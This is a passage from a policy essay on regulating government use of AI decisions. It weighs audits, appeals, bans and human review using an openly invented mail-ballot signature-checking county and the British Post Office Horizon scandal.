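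An independent audit can find mistakes that nobody has complained about. Spain's policy requires audits of the algorithms that its courts use. Election auditors can check results against paper ballots, but many AI decisions, including predictions of fraud, leave nothing as reliable to check against. Studies of election audits give mixed evidence on whether audits raise public confidence. Audits may also do little to reduce harm if the auditor depends on the company being audited for future work.

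A right to appeal lets people get individual mistakes corrected. ABC News reported that election staff in Washington, D.C., compare signatures by eye and notify voters whose signatures don't match, who can then return a signed form. In a 2024 memorandum, the White House told federal agencies to provide human consideration and remedies when AI contributed to certain decisions against people, according to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026). The government has since replaced that memorandum. Appeals can't correct wrongful approvals, because nobody appeals those, and they don't help people who never hear about a decision. They might still make people feel more in control, because Wuttke and colleagues' participants reacted strongly to the idea of decisions that are hard to contest.

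The three views of how governments should respond to distrust lead to different judgments of these rules:

| Rule | Restrictions should follow measured risk | Public distrust is a reason to restrict | Systems should be checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Only if the replacement does less harm | Yes, if the distrust is widespread and lasting | Only if nobody can check the system |
| Ban on final decisions by AI | Only if people decide better | Yes, because a person remains answerable | Not enough unless officials record their reasons |
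| Suspension with a stated test | Yes, if the risk is unknown and waiting is cheap | Yes, especially if the public helps to choose the test | Yes, if outsiders can see the results |
| Mandatory human review | Only if reviewers catch enough mistakes | Yes, if people want a human involved | Only if outsiders can see how often reviewers overrule the AI |
| Disclosure | Useful mainly for finding risks | Yes, because people are entitled to know | Only if they can test what they learn |
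| Independent audit | Yes, because it measures the risk | Yes, if distrustful people accept the auditor | Yes, if the auditor has evidence that doesn't come from the system |
| Right to appeal | Yes, if it corrects enough mistakes for its cost | Yes, because it gives people some control | Yes, if they can see the evidence against them |

Suspensions, audits and appeals have some support from all three views, so legislators who disagree about how much distrust should count could still agree on one of these measures. A full ban is harder to agree on because its supporters and opponents often disagree about whether public distrust is enough to justify it.

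### An invented county and its signatures

The Brennan Center's *Mail Voting Accuracy* counts 31 states that compare signatures on mail ballots. Imagine a county in one of them that receives 100,000 mail ballots and has to choose between human, software and combined checks. The county and all of its figures are invented, though some are close to real ones:

- 100 of the ballots have forged signatures, far more than officials normally find.
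- Staff cost $30 an hour and spend a minute on each envelope. They wrongly reject 0.8% of genuine signatures, which lies between the rates that Herndon and colleagues found for White and Hispanic voters in Washington State. They catch half of the forgeries.
- The software costs $20,000 per election. It flags 6% of genuine signatures and 70% of forged ones. VentureBeat's *Automatic signature verification software threatens to disenfranchise U.S. voters* mentions a study in which one program was at least 94% accurate, while the software in North Carolina's pilot flagged almost 11% of ballots.
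- In the combined check, the software accepts every signature that it doesn't flag. Staff spend five minutes on each flagged one and reject 8% of the genuine signatures and half of the forgeries.
- The county contacts every voter whose ballot it rejects, at $3 each, and 60% of the genuine voters fix the problem.

| | People only | Software only | Software, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine ballots rejected at first | 800 | 6,000 | 480 |
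| Genuine ballots still rejected after voters can respond | 320 | 2,400 | 190 |
| Forged ballots accepted | 50 | 30 | 65 |
| Cost of checking | $50,000 | $20,000 | $35,000 |
| Cost including contact with voters | $53,000 | $38,000 | $37,000 |

Software alone is cheapest if the county doesn't have to contact the voters it turns away. If the county does contact them, software alone costs slightly more than the combined check and loses about 12 times as many genuine votes. Giving voters a chance to respond reduces lost votes in every column, and it helps most where the first check is worst.

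The combined check loses the fewest genuine votes but accepts the most forgeries. Nobody looks at the 30 forgeries the software misses, and staff approve 35 of the 70 it flags. Compared with people alone, the combined check saves about 130 genuine votes and $16,000 but accepts 15 more forged ballots. Someone who thinks one accepted forgery is worse than nine lost votes would still choose people alone, and nobody can tell from error rates whether that view is right.

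The result depends on how staff respond to the software's warnings. If they reject more than about 13% of the genuine signatures it flags, the combined check turns away more genuine voters than people alone would. North Carolina's boards stayed far below that rate. But if staff rejected about 40% of genuine signatures, as the untrained participants in Herndon's experiment did, the combined check would wrongly reject 2,400 ballots at first, three times as many as people alone. The county should run a trial with its own staff before it adopts the software.

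An audit would measure wrongful rejections better than missed forgeries. Staff could learn a lot about wrongful rejections by checking a few hundred rejected envelopes. But a random sample of 1,000 accepted envelopes would have about a 73% chance of containing none of the software's 30 missed forgeries. The trial should therefore include planted forgeries, which North Carolina's pilot lacked.

*Signed, Sealed, Counted?* gives the county little reason to expect its choice to change public confidence much. If residents distrusted the software, the county could publish the rate of wrongful rejections and let residents watch the staff reviews before anyone proposed a ban. If they mainly feared forged ballots, banning the software wouldn't reassure them unless they believed people were better at catching forgeries.

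### When the risk is high and few people worry

Sometimes the public trusts a system that is doing serious harm. From 1999 to 2015, the British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches because its accounting software, Horizon, showed that money was missing, though much of it never was. The OECD points out that Horizon wasn't AI, but the scandal shows what happens when officials don't question a computer's output. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and its supplier held most of that evidence. In 2019, a High Court judge found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls. Most of the public paid little attention until a television drama told the story in January 2024.

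AI could produce the same pattern, which Wuttke and colleagues call "failure by success". Early gains in speed and cost make people trust government more, so agencies use AI more widely. The loss of skilled staff and the difficulty of contesting decisions become apparent only later. This is a prediction, because their experiment doesn't follow anyone over time. But the experiment does show that describing AI's benefits without its risks can raise trust.

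People may also react less strongly when software causes the harm. Laux and colleagues cite research in which discrimination by an algorithm caused less outrage than discrimination by a person. If that is true outside experiments, a biased system could remain in place longer than a biased official, even if it affected many more people.

A legislature that acts only on public distrust would do nothing in such a case. Acting on measured risk works better, but someone has to measure it, and the agency and its supplier may not want to. In the British experiment, telling people that AI decisions were hard to contest lowered their trust in government, so an agency that wants good survey results has a reason not to disclose this.

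The gap between trust and risk also affects which rule is likely to work. People appeal when they suspect a mistake, so a right to appeal protects them least when they trust the system too much. A claimant who assumes the computer must be right may repay money she never owed. A compulsory audit of randomly chosen decisions doesn't depend on anyone suspecting a mistake. It can also find wrongful approvals, which may matter to the public even though the people approved have no reason to appeal.

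Legislators can also require agencies to record suspected faults and publish the number. Many people who ran Post Office branches complained about Horizon, and later testified that helpline staff had told them nobody else was having problems with it. A published count would have shown them that this was untrue, years before the problems were covered in court or on television.
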